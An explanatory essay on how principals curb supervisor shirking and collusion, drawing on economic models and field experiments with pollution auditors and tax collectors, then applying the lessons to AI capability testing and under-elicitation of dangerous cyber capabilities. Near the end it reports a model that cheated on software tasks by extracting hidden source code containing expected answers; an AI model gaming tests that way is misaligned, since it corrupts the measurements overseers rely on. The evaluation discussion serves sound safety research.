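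The agency could combine both kinds of test. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose 20% of plants have real violations and the agency plants violations at another 5%, where undercover operators offer the inspector 90 if she finds one. She finds half of each kind, so a reward of 8 for each violation she reports makes looking worthwhile. Any offer of 90 she receives has an 80% chance of being real. If the agency takes back the money in tests, she gains 72 on average by accepting, compared with 8 by reporting. A penalty of 320 for failing a test would remove that advantage.

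The agency would then get effort and honest reports for an average of 1 per inspection, whereas outbidding the operator would cost it 9. Unlike a penalty for exposed misses, the penalty for taking an undercover operator's money never falls on an honest inspector through bad luck.

Secret tests work only if the supervisor can't tell a test from a real case. An undercover operator can pose as a stranger offering cash, but he can't easily pose as a plant manager she has known for ten years, who has never had to mention money. The favours between old acquaintances that Tirole describes would probably continue under a programme that ended cash bribes.

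### Hiding what the supervisor earns

The principal can also keep the supervisor's pay secret from the agent, so that he doesn't know how large a bribe to offer. In an earlier example, Ortner and Chassang's random rewards made advance agreements harder to make, but they mainly study bribes that an agent pays after committing an offence. In their model, the supervisor sees the offence without having to look for it. The principal pays her more than she could earn elsewhere and dismisses her if it catches her making a false report.

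Suppose an offence is worth 50 to the agent, a report would cost him 100, and the principal detects 10% of false reports. If the supervisor would lose 500 in extra pay if caught, she expects to lose 50 by lying. The agent then has to bribe her with about 50, his whole gain from the offence, so he has no reason to offend. With any lower fixed wage, he could pay the bribe and still profit.

Suppose the principal gives the extra 500 to half its supervisors and nothing extra to the others, and the agent can't tell which kind he faces. A bribe of 50 would persuade either kind, but it would use up his gain. A token bribe would persuade only the supervisors with no extra pay, so half the time he would be reported, at an average cost of 50. Either way, he gains nothing by offending, yet the average wage premium has fallen from 500 to 250. The cheapest arrangement in Ortner and Chassang's model spreads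 the premiums between 0 and 500 and lowers the average to about 153. It works even though many of the supervisors would take a small bribe, because the agent doesn't know which ones.

Ortner and Chassang compare this to Operation Ampscam in New York City. Police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to approve poor work. A contractor couldn't tell the police from ordinary inspectors. The arrests fit a version of the model in which some contractors risk offering a bribe that only an ordinary inspector would accept.

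The method works only if supervisors cannot prove what they earn. A well-paid supervisor might want to tell the agent that she is expensive to bribe, but a poorly paid one would say the same to get a larger bribe, so the agent cannot rely on the claim unless she can prove it with, for example, a pay slip. Ortner and Chassang suggest that the principal could instead vary how closely it checks each supervisor's reports, which is harder for her to document. Varying scrutiny is also fairer than varying pay, because closer checks take no income from a supervisor who reports truthfully.

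Random pay can make bribery easier if supervisors already differ in how reluctant they are to take bribes. Suppose a supervisor accepts 4% of the time when the bribe exceeds her expected loss of wages by 20, 16% of the time when it exceeds it by 40, and 36% of the time when it exceeds it by 60. If every supervisor expects to lose 20, a bribe of 60 succeeds 16% of the time. If half expect to lose nothing and half expect to lose 40, it succeeds 36% of the time with the first group and 4% with the second, for an average of 20%. Random pay would make bribery harder if the chance of acceptance rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

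A principal is unlikely to know which case it is in, but Ortner and Chassang show that it can find out by comparing reports from supervisors whose pay already differs. Suppose 10% of inspectors have low pay and report violations at 4% of plants, 80% have medium pay and report them at 5%, and 10% have high pay and report them at 9%. Overall, they report violations at 5.3% of plants. If half the inspectors had low pay and half had high pay, and operators behaved as they do now, they would report violations at 6.5%. If medium pay is midway between low and high, the wage bill would be the same. A small step towards this wider spread of pay would therefore reduce violations.

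A rise or fall in total reports is a poor measure of whether the change worked, because operators will respond by committing fewer violations and offering different bribes. Ortner and Chassang cite a study of India by Iyer and colleagues, who found that greater representation of women in local government led to more reports of crimes against women but fewer actual crimes.

These secret rewards don't give a supervisor a reason to search, because the supervisor in Ortner and Chassang's model never has to. In the running example, any inspector whose secret reward was below 10 would stop searching. An agency that also needs inspectors to search could vary the rewards only above 10.

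### One officer over another, or two side by side

Mishra compares two roles for a second supervisor. She can be an overseer who checks whether the inspector took a bribe, or a second inspector who checks the same agent. Mishra assumes that everyone, including the overseer, will take bribes if it pays. Kofman and Lawarrée's earlier model used an external auditor who was always honest, which makes the principal's problem much easier.

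In Mishra's numerical example, an offence is worth 15 to the agent, the fine is 16, and a supervisor earns 8 for reporting him. The example doesn't specify the cost of full effort, which is assumed here to be 4 for each supervisor. As in his one-supervisor model, half the effort gives half the chance of catching an offender, and bribes split the gain equally.

A single inspector can't deter the offence. Even if she catches the offender every time, he gains 15 and pays her a bribe of 12, so he always offends and she always takes the bribe instead of reporting him.

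Adding an overseer who can discover the bribe exposes the inspector to a penalty of 20. The overseer also takes bribes, and charges the inspector 10 to say nothing. If the overseer has an 80% chance of discovering the bribe, the inspector expects to pay the overseer 8. The inspector therefore asks the agent for more, and the bribe they agree on rises from 12 to 16, the same as the fine. After paying the overseer, the inspector keeps 8 on average, which is what she would earn by reporting the agent. She is indifferent between the two, and takes the bribe about 85% of the time. The agent pays 16 whenever she catches him, whether as a bribe or as a fine, so corruption no longer weakens deterrence, though it is still widespread.

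With two inspectors watching the same agent, bribery disappears for a different reason. Each has a 75% chance of catching him. If one catches him and accepts a bribe, the other may still catch him and demand 12, which costs him 9 on average. The first inspector's silence is therefore worth only 16 − 9 = 7 to him, and she reports him because she can earn 8 by doing so.

| Who watches | Chance of an offence | Chance of catching an offender | Total cost of effort | What happens to a find |
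|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 100% | 100% | 4 | She takes a bribe of 12 |
| An inspector and her overseer | 50% | 94% | 6.95 | The inspector takes a bribe of 16 in 85% of cases |
| Two inspectors | 80% | 94% | 6 | The inspector who finds it first reports it |

Two inspectors are honest and put in less total effort than an inspector and her overseer, but the agent offends 80% of the time instead of 50% because the inspectors duplicate each other's work. Together they catch 94% of offenders, but a single inspector could catch as many with less than two-thirds of their combined effort. Both inspectors find the offender in 56% of offences, and only one can collect the reward, so a find is worth an average of 5 to an inspector instead of 8. Looking is therefore worthwhile for her only if offences are more common.

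The honest structure is therefore not always better. With these numbers, the two inspectors are better only if an offence does society a net harm of less than about 3. If the harm is much greater, the corrupt hierarchy is better because it prevents more offences, unless bribery itself does harm that Mishra's basic measure of welfare leaves out.

However, the hierarchy works only if the inspector faces a substantial penalty. If the penalty were 8 instead of 20, even an overseer who discovered every bribe couldn't restore deterrence. Two inspectors could still restore it with a reward of 7.5, though the agent would offend about 85% of the time. If the agency could pay a reward above the fine, that would be enough to keep a single inspector honest, and adding a second would only increase effort and the number of offences.

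The result depends heavily on Mishra's assumption that the two inspectors don't collude with each other. An agent who could bribe both at once would pay up to 16 for their silence, while they could earn only a single reward of 8 between them by reporting him. A total bribe of 12 would therefore make all three better off. Two inspectors who share a car would not find this hard to arrange, though two from different agencies might.

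The hierarchy also relies on the convenient assumption that an overseer can detect a bribe directly. Mishra suggests that the overseer could check the agent instead. If she found an offence that the inspector hadn't reported, the agency would treat it as evidence of bribery and penalise the inspector. This would give inspectors another reason to look hard, but it would also punish those who honestly missed an offence.

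### When the supervisor makes mistakes

Mishra's supervisors can miss an offence, but they never accuse an innocent person. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, study a supervisor who sometimes makes false accusations, and find that collusion can then be useful because it partly corrects them.

They consider a team of two workers. The owner sees whether their project succeeds, and a supervisor then rates each worker as having worked or shirked. Her ratings are accurate with some probability and random otherwise. She can change a rating only with the help of the worker concerned, who may pay her to do so.

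The owner can make collusion unprofitable by paying a worker only for a good rating and paying the supervisor the same amount for each bad one. Changing a rating then brings them no extra money to share. But a worker who did his job and received a bad rating by mistake gets nothing, so the owner has to offer higher wages to make working worthwhile.

Che and colleagues find that the owner can sometimes do better by allowing some collusion. If the supervisor rates both workers as shirkers, the owner pays both in full, because the contract gives each worker a reason to work as long as the other does, so two bad ratings must be a mistake. If only one worker gets a bad rating, he can give the supervisor part of his wage to change it and still keep the rest. The bribe reduces his loss when the rating is wrong, but also when he did shirk.

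Suppose effort costs each worker 1, the project always succeeds if both work and succeeds half the time if one shirks, and a worker who bribes the supervisor gives her half his wage. The owner's wage bill then depends on how often the supervisor rates both workers correctly.

| Both ratings correct | Wage bill without a supervisor | Wage bill if the contract prevents collusion | Wage bill if the contract allows some collusion |
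|---|---|---|---|
| 33% of the time | 4 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| 50% of the time | 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 85% of the time | 4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

An owner should ignore the supervisor's ratings if they are very inaccurate, and prevent collusion if they are accurate. Allowing bribes is cheapest only in between, which with these numbers is a narrow range, from ratings that are correct 40% of the time to 57%. The range shrinks further if workers bargain well, since a shirker who can buy a good rating cheaply has less to fear from being caught.

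If the owner did without the bribe and instead paid the badly rated worker half his wage and the supervisor the other half, a new problem would arise when both ratings are bad. The supervisor would earn nothing by reporting them truthfully, but she could help one worker improve his rating and collect half of the other's wage.

Allowing collusion also has no benefit when there is only one worker, because no single rating is obviously wrong. An inspector visiting one chemical plant monitors only one party, so the result gives her agency no reason to tolerate bribes.

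Che, Huang and Zhang take the supervisor's accuracy as given, and their contracts could encourage her to shirk if she could choose it. When both workers do their jobs, an accurate supervisor gives two good ratings and earns nothing under either contract. If the contract is designed for ratings that are correct half the time, a supervisor who guessed would be better off than one who looked, because she would earn an average of 2 if the contract prevents collusion and about 0.5 in bribes if it allows some.

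## What have field experiments found about auditors and inspectors?

An agency that sees only its supervisors' reports can't tell shirking from collusion, but researchers can sometimes repeat the supervisors' measurements and compare the results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this for private auditors of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They and the state's Pollution Control Board randomly assigned 233 plants to new audit rules for two years, while 240 others kept the old rules.

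### When plants choose their own auditors

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the plant's waste water and air emissions, and report to the plant and the state pollution board. The penalties look strict on paper, since the board can withdraw the certification of an auditor who files an inaccurate report and close a plant that files no report.

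In practice, a plant could shop for a lenient auditor and make payment depend on the report's findings. A reputation for leniency therefore brought an audit firm more business. The official fee could buy a favourable report, so plants didn't need to pay secret bribes. The board considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The researchers hired engineering colleges to repeat some of the auditors' measurements without warning, at the same places in the plant. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. They put 73% of plants in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 59% of the plants above the limit and only 19% in that band.

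In every third-party audit market that Duflo and colleagues know of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies with two credit ratings, one from an agency paid by the companies it rates and one from an agency paid by investors. The two ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. However, in a companion paper on Gujarat, Duflo and her coauthors found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, which limits the incentive to be lenient.

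### Did auditors falsify readings or never take them?

Low audit fees suggest that auditors often skipped the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory tests account for about 26,000 rupees of an auditor's costs, so an audit without them would cost perhaps 14,000, close to the price of the cheapest reports.

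The repeat measurements are harder to interpret. The table combines the paper's estimates from late in the second year for all the pollutants it compares.

| Who took the reading | Under 75% of the limit | 75–100% of the limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors, old rules | 48% | 37% | 16% |
| Colleges, same plants | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Auditors, new rules | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Colleges, same plants | 52% | 9% | 39% |

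(Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Under the old rules, auditors reported about as many readings far below the limit as the colleges found. Those readings would have disappeared from the reports if auditors had never taken samples and had written a figure just under the limit for every plant. Almost all the extra readings just under the limit correspond to missing readings above it, as we would expect if auditors knew which plants were dirty and lowered only those figures. But they could have known this without taking a sample, perhaps because the plant's manager told them, or they could have invented a plausible spread of figures.

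The particulate matter readings, however, point to shirking. The colleges found more very low readings than the auditors reported, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very clean chimney. An auditor who had measured the chimney and wanted to please the plant would have had no reason to make it look dirtier than it was.

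A repeat measurement can show that a figure is wrong, but not whether the auditor ever had the right one. Sampling records and laboratory invoices would be better evidence of that. Whether the auditor had the right figure matters less in this market than in theory, because if the plant and the auditor agree on the report's contents in advance, collecting samples wastes money for both.

### What happened under the new rules

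The researchers assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random. They paid them from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, which was enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

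The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements, and under the new rules the gap was about 5 points. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from attracting more honest auditors.

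Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants influence the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

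Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off its electricity or water more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% above the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. An honest report therefore had little effect on the penalty a mild offender could expect.

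Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the board responded by changing its regulations to make audits independent.

### Which part of the reform mattered?

The experiment didn't test which parts of the new rules mattered, because every plant under them got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some parts to fail on their own. Repeat measurements would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, since a lenient auditor would keep winning business. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling. If the fee rose without repeat measurements, the auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the plant.

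There is weaker evidence about the individual parts of the new rules. The pollution levels that auditors reported under these rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. There was no similar jump under the old rules. Duflo and her coauthors think the earlier decline happened because plants were cleaning up, but auditors may also have become more lenient as they learned that errors went unpunished. Either way, the timing of the jump suggests that the bonus had an effect. Repeat measurements may also have had an effect, since auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules too.

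By the effort condition, the bonus alone was probably too small to make auditors sample. Moving from the lowest pay band to the highest earned an auditor at most 17,500 rupees more per audit, while doing the work cost about 26,000. This comparison relies on average costs, but it fits the first-year results, when auditors reported more pollution under the new rules before any bonus existed. Many auditors presumably also feared losing future assignments or their certification.

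It also fits a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, which Duflo and colleagues cite. Higher wages reduced corruption there only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

The Gujarat reform addressed both shirking and collusion. A repeat measurement exposes a false figure whether the auditor invented it to save effort or altered it to please the plant, so the board didn't need to know which had happened. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much each failure contributed to the original problem or to the false reports that remained. It also didn't measure bribes under the new rules.

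Similar reforms should work best where someone else can repeat the supervisor's measurement soon afterwards by a standard method. They would be harder to apply to financial audits, where a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. They also warn that the gains might shrink over periods longer than two years if auditors began to collude with the people who check their work.

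### Paying tax collectors for what they collect

The bonus in Gujarat rewarded auditors for accuracy, whatever they found. In Punjab, Pakistan, Khan and colleagues studied rewards for finding more tax to collect. These rewards raised both revenue and reported bribes, which shows what happens when the reward is much smaller than the agent's gain from concealment.

Tax collectors in Punjab calculate a property's tax from its size, location and use. The tax rate on rented homes is ten times the rate on owner-occupied homes, so a collector who records a rented home as owner-occupied can cut the owner's tax by 90%. The department has few independent checks on these records. The official valuation of a typical property was about 19% below the researchers' estimate.

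Each of the province's 482 tax units has a team of three officials. By the second year, public lotteries had assigned 218 of the units to one of three pay schemes. Under the simplest, the team received between 20% and 40% of the revenue it collected above a benchmark based on past years, with an average of about 30%, or roughly 10% for each official. The second used the same formula but added or subtracted up to three-quarters of basic salary, depending on how satisfied taxpayers were and how accurate the valuations were. Under the third, a committee of senior officials ranked the teams on a wider set of criteria. Many officials at least doubled their salaries.

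| Pay scheme | Extra revenue in the second year | Department's return on the bonuses it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue alone | 14% | 35% to 51% |
| Revenue, satisfaction and accuracy | 10% | 14% to 28% |
| Committee's ranking | 6%, which may be due to chance | −14% to 0% |

The bonuses mattered more than the progress reports and meetings that came with them. In the second year, Khan and colleagues gave the staff of some other units the same reports and meetings without a bonus, and this had no statistically significant effect on revenue.

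### Did the bonuses strengthen collusion?

Khan and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the collector already knows what each owner should pay. If they hide the true tax, the owner risks having the property sealed, and the collector risks punishment or a bad conscience. Suppose the tax is 1,000 rupees, each of them counts these risks as a loss of 200, and they split the gain from a deal equally. The bribe is then 500. With a 10% bonus, the collector gives up 100 by hiding the tax, so the bribe rises to 550 and the deal survives. If the owner counted the risks as a loss of 500 and the collector as a loss of 450, the same bonus would end the deal, because their combined loss of 1,050 would exceed the 1,000 saved in tax.

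The survey results fit this account. Property owners in the units with bonuses reported more frequent bribes, and the going bribe they reported for a property like theirs was 594 rupees (32%) higher than in the units without bonuses. Owners of properties that collectors had added to the tax rolls or revalued did not report the same rise. These properties produced the extra revenue, and there were 83 more of them per unit than in the units without bonuses, where the average was 97.

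The evidence on the size of bribes is weaker than that on revenue. The increase of 594 rupees is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and a 95% confidence interval would run from a small decrease to an increase of more than 1,200 rupees. Khan and colleagues also relied on owners' estimates of what others would pay, because few people in a pilot survey would answer questions about their own bribes.

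Several findings suggest that collectors raised more revenue mostly by revealing properties they already knew about, rather than by searching harder. More than half of the newly listed properties dated from before the experiment, and a third were over five years old. The properties that predated the experiment were more likely to be rented than those that really were new, and it is hard to tell from the street whether a property is rented. Collectors with bonuses didn't report working longer hours, and they spent more time in the office and less in the field.

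Some of the missing properties may reflect shirking rather than bribery, since a collector might have known about a new shop and not bothered to fill in the forms. The higher bribes are the main evidence of collusion, because extra effort by an honest collector wouldn't raise them. Extra effort may still have contributed to the increase, since a corrupt collector who looks harder can find more owners to take bribes from.

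The Punjab experiment therefore gives qualified support to the idea that pay for effort can strengthen collusion. The bonuses seem to have made collusion more expensive for most owners, but there is no sign that collectors hid more tax than before, and some deals ended. The experiment mostly rewarded collectors for disclosing information they already had, so it is weaker evidence about inspectors who must work hard before they know anything.

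Khan and colleagues found no substantial difference in bribes between the three schemes, so rewarding satisfaction and accuracy didn't solve the bribery problem either. Taxpayer satisfaction is a doubtful measure of honesty, since an owner who has paid a bribe for a lower tax bill may be satisfied. Khan and colleagues recommend combining performance pay with stricter monitoring and direct penalties for taking bribes.

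### Inspections late in the day

Supervisors also report less for reasons that have little to do with pay or bribes. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections to see whether an inspector's schedule affected how many violations she cited. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, they found that citations fall by 3.2% with each further inspection in the day, so an inspector's fourth visit would produce about 9% fewer than her first. Visits that might keep her at work past the end of her shift produce 5.1% fewer citations.

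This decline suggests that inspectors put in less effort later in the day rather than colluding, since a restaurant has no obvious reason to offer a larger bribe when it is inspected later. This inference holds only if restaurants visited late are similar to those visited early. If inspectors left the easier restaurants for the afternoon, the same decline would appear even if they worked just as hard.

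Citations alone can't show whether an inspector stopped looking for violations or stopped recording them. An inspector who notices a cracked tile at 4:45 might leave it out of her report because recording it would delay her trip home, even though no one offered her anything to hide it.

*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* also finds that inspectors cite more violations at an establishment when the previous one they visited had worse compliance. Neither bribes from the next establishment nor the effort of inspecting it explains this effect. An agency that compares inspectors by the number of violations they cite should therefore account for the order of their visits before accusing anyone of shirking or taking bribes.

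These effects are small compared with the failures in Gujarat, where auditors under the old rules reported only about a third as many readings above the limit as the colleges found. The settings are too different to compare closely, but a tired but motivated inspector seems much more useful than an auditor with no incentive to look for violations.

### Familiarity and rotation

Gujarat and Punjab both rotated supervisors before the experiments began. An audit firm in Gujarat could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and most tax inspectors in Punjab moved to a new unit every two or three years. False audits and bribes were still common. Neither experiment compared places with and without rotation, so the problems might have been worse without it.

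In Gujarat, audit firms had to give up a client after three years, but the plant could still choose its next auditor. Audit firms therefore still needed a reputation for leniency to attract new clients. Random assignment removed the advantage of that reputation because plants no longer chose their auditors.

Tax collectors in Punjab told Khan and colleagues that influential taxpayers could have them transferred, and used this to justify collecting less. Property owners with a close friend or relative in politics also seemed less likely to face a revaluation in units without bonuses, but not in units with them. The researchers caution that this last result is one of many they examined.

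Some psychologists and management scholars doubt that financial incentives can overcome familiarity. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman, Loewenstein and others, who argued that auditors closely involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat audit firms that worked under both sets of rules were able to report more truthfully. But random assignment loosened their ties to the plants at the same time as their incentives changed, so the experiment doesn't show that better pay alone would have made an auditor chosen by the plant report truthfully.

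## Why is it hard to tell how hard an AI tester tried?

In Gujarat, engineering colleges exposed false pollution readings by repeating the measurements with a standard method. An AI tester's clean report is harder to check, because nobody has a standard method for finding out everything an AI model can do.

The principal here is the public, or a regulator acting for it, who wants to know whether a new model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. The supervisor is the tester, which may be an outside organisation, a government institute or a team inside the company that built the model. That company, the developer, is the agent. It wants to release the model, and a dangerous capability could mean a delay or costly safeguards. In the running example's notation, v is the chance that the model has the capability, and d is the chance that testing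 reveals it if the model has it.

Like the plant inspector, the tester can prove that a problem exists but not that there is none. A full record of a model breaking into a test network is good evidence that the model can do so. If the model fails, either it lacks the ability or the tester didn't set it up well enough to succeed.

### What elicitation involves

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the main techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, or have it produce several answers and pick the best. They can also build a scaffold, software that leads the model through a task in repeated steps. According to AISI, research indicates that such techniques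 can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training.

Guidelines from METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, describe the work step by step. The tester first trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. The model then attempts practice tasks, and the tester reads through its failures and sorts them by cause.

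Some failures are spurious: they are easy to fix and don't reflect a real limit. For example, a bug may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds when a little more training would have it comply. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, are real and have no obvious fix. Others involve trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one task would hurt on another. A model that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but checking less could cause errors elsewhere.

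The tester fixes all the spurious failures, makes an honest attempt to fix the others, and repeats the process until it has dealt with every major kind of failure, or at least the five most important. The model then takes the actual test. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

Under-elicitation is testing that fails to reveal a model's real capability because the tester did too little elicitation or the wrong kind. A score therefore shows only what the model did with particular prompts, tools and computation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes the elicitation. *Declare and Justify* (2024) treats adequate elicitation as an assumption that testers should state and defend.

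### How far can the method move a score?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model, 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions.

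ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the standard set-up to compare different developers' models on equal terms, so the lower score isn't a sign of shirking. The benchmark also isn't a test of dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). It was puzzled by the model's low scores and had a commercial reason to look for a better set-up. A developer whose model scores low on a test of dangerous capabilities has no such reason.

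Tests of hacking ability provide more direct evidence. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments in which AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave models much larger budgets than testers usually allow. AISI measured its budgets in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

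A gap of that size would change d a lot. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous attack, and the tester gives it five independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, with the small budget, and 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, with the large one. If v is 20%, the chance that the model has the capability despite a clean report is 16% in the first case and 4% in the second. These figures are close to those of the shirking and diligent inspectors in the first worked example, even though the tester makes five attempts in both cases.

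AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a later analysis of 80% time horizons, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

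Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. AISI found that the time horizon of models released over the previous year rose about 60% more steeply when it tested them with the larger budget. A test that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be a weak test of this year's, even if the tester puts in the same work.

More computation doesn't help on every kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models expanded budgets on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. The models could condense their earlier work when their context windows filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, they learned whether each answer was right.

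| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
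| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed existing data from 71 cyber tasks, in which a model proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that budget didn't show how well they could do.

Testers can vary more than the amount of computation. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to improve an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. They tried five methods: allowing more attempts, allowing more steps per attempt, rewriting the prompt after a failure, training the model on its own successes, and having it redesign its workflow. With the equivalent of eight hours on one advanced AI chip, they improved its performance by more than 40% relative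 to the baseline.

The tasks came from a competition for high school students, so the result is weak evidence about serious attacks, but it is better evidence about how testers work. Wei and colleagues compared their methods with those of seven earlier studies and assessments, including OpenAI's tests of its o3 model. Five of the seven had allowed repeated attempts, but none had tried rewriting prompts, training the model on its successes or having it redesign its workflow.

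Additional elicitation can also achieve very little. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reported that training its open-weight model gpt-oss specifically for cyber tasks barely helped. None of the other methods it listed added more than four percentage points. The model already had extensive training in carrying out tasks on its own, and most of its remaining failures came from weaknesses in that general skill.

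METR also saw only modest gains from token budgets beyond 5 million when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks in November 2025, though it allowed up to 32 million per attempt. The model appeared to do much worse with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than with the one METR normally used. The length of task it completed half the time was about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's scaffold and less than an hour with Codex, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical.

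A regulator therefore can't correct for weak elicitation by adding a fixed amount to every score. The right correction might be almost nothing, or it might raise a 2-hour horizon to 14 hours.

### Why don't logs and hours settle it?

A tester's records can expose crude shirking. Under the METR guidelines, an outside reviewer reads the transcripts and checks that every failed run has an explanation. The reviewer would notice if a bug had cut off the instructions or if the model had kept refusing. A graph of the score against the budget would show whether the score was still rising when the test stopped, in which case AISI treats it as a lower bound.

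A tester's records show only what the tester tried. If the tester never thought of training the model further, there is no failed run for a reviewer to question. A flat graph of performance against computation shows only that more computation didn't help with that set-up, so the tester may not have found the model's limit. McFadyen and colleagues say their own results don't rule out larger gains with different scaffolds or tools.

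Hours and spending can be misleading signs of how hard a tester tried. When Astra played ARC-AGI-3 at the "high" level of reasoning effort, the standard set-up cost about $40,700 and scored 54.8%, while the other cost about $18,800 and scored 99.9%. A regulator who judged the two tests by their bills would have trusted the wrong one. A laboratory invoice would have been decent evidence that an auditor in Gujarat had done the work, but an AI tester's computing bill may only show that a poor method ran for a long time.

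Testers also have to use judgement when they sort failures. A failure counts as real if it has no obvious fix, so testers who don't look hard for fixes will classify more failures as real. The METR guidelines ask testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, but a tester who never looked for one can truthfully sign this. The guidelines suggest that ideally another team should try to beat the score, which would be a better check.

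Even complete records can leave the result uncertain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A tester who wanted a clean result could have published only the lowest figure, which would have been consistent with the logs.

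Later discoveries don't always show how hard the tester tried either. Suppose a tester reports finding no dangerous capabilities, and six months later somebody reveals one by using a new kind of scaffold. The tester may have been lazy, or the scaffold may not have existed at the time of the test.

### Why a search may be weak

Low effort is only one cause of under-elicitation. A diligent tester may have too little time, like the inspector in Lukyanov's model who is willing to audit but lacks the means. METR had ten days with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, too few to fix all the spurious failures. Small changes to the scaffold had already produced substantial gains, and METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do.

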